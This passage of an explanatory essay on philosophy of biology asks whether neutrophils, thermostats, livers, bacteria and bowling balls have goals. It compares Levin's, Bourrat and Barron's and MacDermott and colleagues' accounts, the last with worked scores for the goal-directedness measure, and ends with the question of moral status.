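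Both views seem to make goals depend on the observer. Someone who could calculate the path of every molecule in a neutrophil could predict where the cell will go without mentioning goals, and so would not need the intentional stance. Dennett's answer was that such a person would miss a real pattern. Neutrophils that start in different places, with their molecules arranged differently, all end up at the bacterium, whether or not anyone needs this pattern to predict where they will go.

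Levin goes further and describes the detection of agency as "fallible, observer-dependent (not objective), and empirical". But an observer can be fallible only if there is something to be wrong about. Perhaps observers' skill affects which ways of controlling a system they discover, but not which ways would work. Someone who has never seen a thermostat may mistakenly think that the only way to warm the room is to rewire the boiler. On this reading, Levin's criterion is more objective than Levin says. However, Levin also tells McShea and Babcock that there is no single objective answer to what problem a system is solving.

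*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that behaviour is not enough to establish agency, because systems that behave alike can work very differently inside. It says a thermostat is not a true agent because it only reacts and can't evaluate alternatives. Excluding thermostats fits most people's intuitions, but the same criterion may exclude bacteria too. Each new direction *E. coli* takes is random, and nothing in its chemotaxis pathway seems to compare the options beforehand.

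### Moving things around

Most tissues fail Bourrat and Barron's relocation test, because they couldn't keep going and reproduce after a random move within their normal surroundings. The test gives more varied results at other levels of biological organisation:

- A human gene fails. Cells start copying DNA only at particular sites, so a gene moved elsewhere in the nucleus would usually not get copied.
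- An autonomous retrotransposon passes. It is a stretch of DNA that encodes the machinery for copying itself to other places in the genome.
- Many cells pass, but not the long motor neurons of large vertebrates.
- Organs usually fail, because a surgeon would have to reconnect them to blood vessels and nerves.
- Most whole organisms pass, and so do many insect colonies. Beekeepers routinely move hives.

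Organoids, small organ-like structures grown from stem cells, seem to be an exception because they can live outside a body. Bourrat and Barron answer that a researcher must first choose the relevant surroundings. If the researcher chooses the laboratory, an organoid still fails, because it would die almost anywhere in the room outside its dish. They admit that this choice is partly arbitrary.

A retrotransposon counts as an agent, which is surprising because it copies itself but does little to get round obstacles. A liver doesn't count, although it corrects its own size. If a surgeon removes part of it, the rest grows back to about the original mass, and livers transplanted from small dogs into large ones grew to suit the larger bodies.

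So the test seems to measure independence more than goal-directedness. Bourrat and Barron claim only that it identifies candidates for having goals, and the only goals they consider are survival and reproduction. The test is more useful for deciding whose goal something is. Regrowing the liver would count as the body's goal, because the body can live independently and the liver can't. A neutrophil is a borderline case because it can survive on its own for a while but doesn't divide once mature.

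Bourrat and Barron also distinguish weak from strong teleology. A system with weak teleology sustains itself, but physics and chemistry could in principle explain it completely. Strong teleology, which they place outside biology, would be something that only goals could explain, even in principle. On this view, both people watching Rogers's film could be right, because a cell can pursue a bacterium in the weak sense while everything it does is chemistry.

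Fulda's position doesn't fit neatly into either category. Fulda says that everything with a goal is physical, but that goals explain things mechanisms can't, such as why a cheetah turned left and not right. Bourrat and Barron suspect that claims like this often tacitly assume something incompatible with physics. But Fulda doesn't say that goals act as forces, and an explanation can differ from the one physics gives without contradicting physics.

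### Seven cases

The table applies these accounts to seven systems. Many of the verdicts extend an account to a system it wasn't designed to cover. Bourrat and Barron, for example, limit their test to biology.

| System | History of selection | Maintains itself | A field guides it | Goal-based tools work | Survives relocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No, only a designer's purpose | No | Arguably, the room's heat | Yes | No |
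| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a gradient | Yes | Yes |
| Human gene | Yes | No | Not obviously | Yes, for predicting evolution | No |
| Liver | Yes | Only as part of a body | Yes, the body's signals | Yes | No |
| Plant | Yes | Yes | Yes, light and gravity | Yes | Usually |
| Ant colony | Disputed | Yes | It guides the ants more than the colony | Yes | Yes |
| Bowling ball | No, only a designer's purpose | No | Yes, gravity | Slightly, according to Levin | No |

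An ant colony has no nervous system of its own, but it is an imperfect example of a system without neurons because every ant has them. Its history is disputed because biologists disagree about how far natural selection acts on whole colonies. For the plant, "usually" overstates how well it would do if someone moved it at random. Most seeds would do well, but a full-grown oak would have to land upright with its roots in the soil.

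The number of yeses doesn't measure how much of an agent each system is, because the columns cover different questions. For the liver, the answers complement each other quite well. Natural selection explains why livers regrow, signals from the body control how much they grow, and the relocation test suggests that the goal belongs to the body.

The disagreement over the thermostat is harder to resolve, because everyone agrees about what it will do if someone opens a window. Levin and Resnik think this behavior makes it an agent. On Moreno and Mossio's account, it isn't one, because its existence doesn't depend on whether the room gets warm. A bacterium, by contrast, will die if it keeps failing to find food. This difference is a good reason to put them in different categories, but it doesn't show that the thermostat has no goal.

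### Does a bowling ball have a goal?

The Levin Lab page describes a bowling ball as having a "nano-goal," while Levin and Resnik hold that a chunk of granite has no intelligence. These claims could both be true, though they seem to conflict, if goals and intelligence are different things.

Levin and Resnik follow the psychologist William James in defining intelligence as reaching the same goal by different means. James compared iron filings with Romeo. If someone puts a card between the filings and a magnet, they press against the card and never go round its edge, but Romeo finds a way over the wall to Juliet. A rolling ball is like the filings because it gets stuck in the first deep hollow, even if there is lower ground just beyond. So perhaps the ball has the goal of getting lower but no intelligence in pursuing it.

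This removes the contradiction, but the ball still doesn't meet some of the other conditions. Levin and Resnik say that agents spend energy to reach their goals, and the ball has only the energy someone gave it by hauling it uphill. It also fails the test Levin described to McShea and Babcock. To send the ball somewhere else, an engineer has to reshape the track, because nothing in the ball corresponds to the thermostat's dial.

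Levin's argument that the roller coaster ball has a goal applies equally to the steel pillars. The designer can leave them to hold up the track, so by the same reasoning they have the goal of standing still. Levin adds that balls obey least-action laws, which physicists can use to work out the path of a ball, a planet or a ray of light. If obeying these laws is enough to have a goal, practically everything has one.

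Levin might welcome that conclusion. Even cold ice has a temperature, and a scale of goal-directedness could likewise give everything a value above zero. But then saying that a neutrophil has a goal would not distinguish it from a pillar, and the people watching Rogers's film would have to argue about how high the neutrophil is on the scale. They would decide that mostly by Levin and Resnik's standards of persistence and plasticity, and by whether someone can reset the goal.

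### Measuring goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues tried to quantify Dennett's idea with a measure they call maximum entropy goal-directedness. It is how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it has a certain goal than by guessing at random. The prediction allows the system to be more or less competent at pursuing the goal, and otherwise assumes its choices are as random as possible.

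Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or right end. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best goal-based model gives the right direction a probability of 0.8, while a random guess gives each direction 0.5. The score is the difference in the average logarithm of the probability that each gives to what the mouse does:

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

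The same formula gives the scores for other mice:

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high for goal-directedness as one that always finds it, because they are equally predictable. MacDermott and colleagues, who proposed this measure, note that one could give the avoider's score a minus sign. They also prove that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect.

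The scores for separate choices add up, so an animal that went the right way in 60 of 100 independent choices of this kind would score about 2, more than a mouse that made one perfect choice. This is reasonable if the score measures the amount of evidence for a goal, which is how MacDermott and colleagues interpret it. It would be misleading as a measure of how strongly the animal pursues the goal.

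They also tested the measure on a simulated agent that had to cross a windy grid without falling off a cliff. The score fell as they made the agent's moves more random. It also fell when they made the target larger, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it.

But a bowling ball can also get the maximum score of 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse. If we put the ball in the middle of a seesaw and tip one end down at random, it always rolls to the lower end, and we can predict this perfectly by assuming that it wants to be there. To distinguish the ball from the mouse, we would need to disturb them in other ways, such as by putting a low wall in front of each. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones, but leave this for later work.

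The measure also tends to favour nearby goals over distant ones. If a bacterium's swimming affects its food supply only by taking it to water rich in attractant, one of their theorems implies that the bacterium scores at least as high for reaching the attractant as for getting food. So a high score for the attractant can't rule out food as the bacterium's real goal. The choice of what to measure matters even more for any system whose behaviour is perfectly regular, because it gets the maximum score if we suppose that its goal is to move exactly as it does.

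Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure can be objective. In one example, a mouse searching a grid that contains no cheese scores zero, because nothing it does affects whether it gets any. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. They also ask what the mouse's goal is, since its behaviour in the grid fits several: it could want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry.

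These examples show that a single experiment can't reveal a goal, but the goal may still exist. An experimenter could put the cheese back and see whether the mouse that had been searching takes it. Feeding the mouse something else first would help show whether it wanted cheese or was only hungry. Such tests will never rule out every other possible description of the goal, but scientists can rarely do that for any hypothesis.

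Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system will help. They trained up to 1,000 simple artificial networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's internal settings which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. This suggests that goals needn't leave an obvious trace, though a better program might have found one. In a thermostat, by contrast, the part that stores the set point is easy to find.

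Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They take an agent to be something that has a boundary, causes its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to reach that goal. They argue that whether something meets each condition depends on choices an observer makes. For example, we can draw a thermostat's boundary in several places, and even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C could have the goal of setting it to 20°C.

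Something can depend on a frame of reference without being a matter of opinion. A train passenger can be at rest relative to the seat but moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the ground, and we have a rule for converting one speed into the other. Abel and colleagues have no such rule for agency, and they say that a frame still needs a precise definition. Even so, some frames are clearly better than others. A working thermostat and one whose output has stuck may look the same on a mild day, but if someone opens a window on a cold day, only the working one will adjust the heating.

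### Agency and moral status

None of the accounts in the table requires an agent to feel anything. Levin and Resnik say an agent need not be conscious, and they count viruses and corporations as possible agents. A person's body keeps regulating its blood sugar during dreamless sleep. So evidence that a neutrophil is an agent is not by itself evidence that it is sentient.

Some kinds of agency may be better evidence of feeling than others. In 2009 Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. The crabs were more likely to leave if the shell was a kind they liked less, as though they were weighing the shock against the value of the shell. If feelings evolved to help animals make such trade-offs, this is some evidence that the crabs felt the shock. A thermostat makes no such trade-off when it keeps to one set point, so its behavior isn't evidence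 of feeling.

Philosophers disagree about whether an agent that feels nothing could still matter morally. Peter Singer thinks that only sentient beings have interests. On his view, a boy who kicks a stone along the road doesn't wrong it, because nothing he does can affect its welfare. A bacterium that feels nothing would have no interests either, however skilfully it finds food.

Paul Taylor argued in *Respect for Nature* (1986) that every living thing, conscious or not, pursues its own good in its own way and deserves moral consideration for that reason. He didn't extend this to machines, because their purposes come from the people who make them. Shelly Kagan has suggested that even a robot without feelings could have moral standing if it had sophisticated enough goals and preferences. If agency matters morally, it is much more important to decide which account of it is right. Taylor's reasoning,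 combined with Levin's account of the bowling ball, might even lead us to worry about the ball, though Taylor could reply that it isn't alive and has no good of its own.

Levin and Resnik say that new living machines raise sharper questions about what we owe the agents we create, but don't answer them. A xenobot would be a difficult case for Taylor, who would have to decide whether people gave it its goals, as they gave the thermostat its set point, or only put together cells that already had goals. Singer would ask whether a xenobot can suffer.
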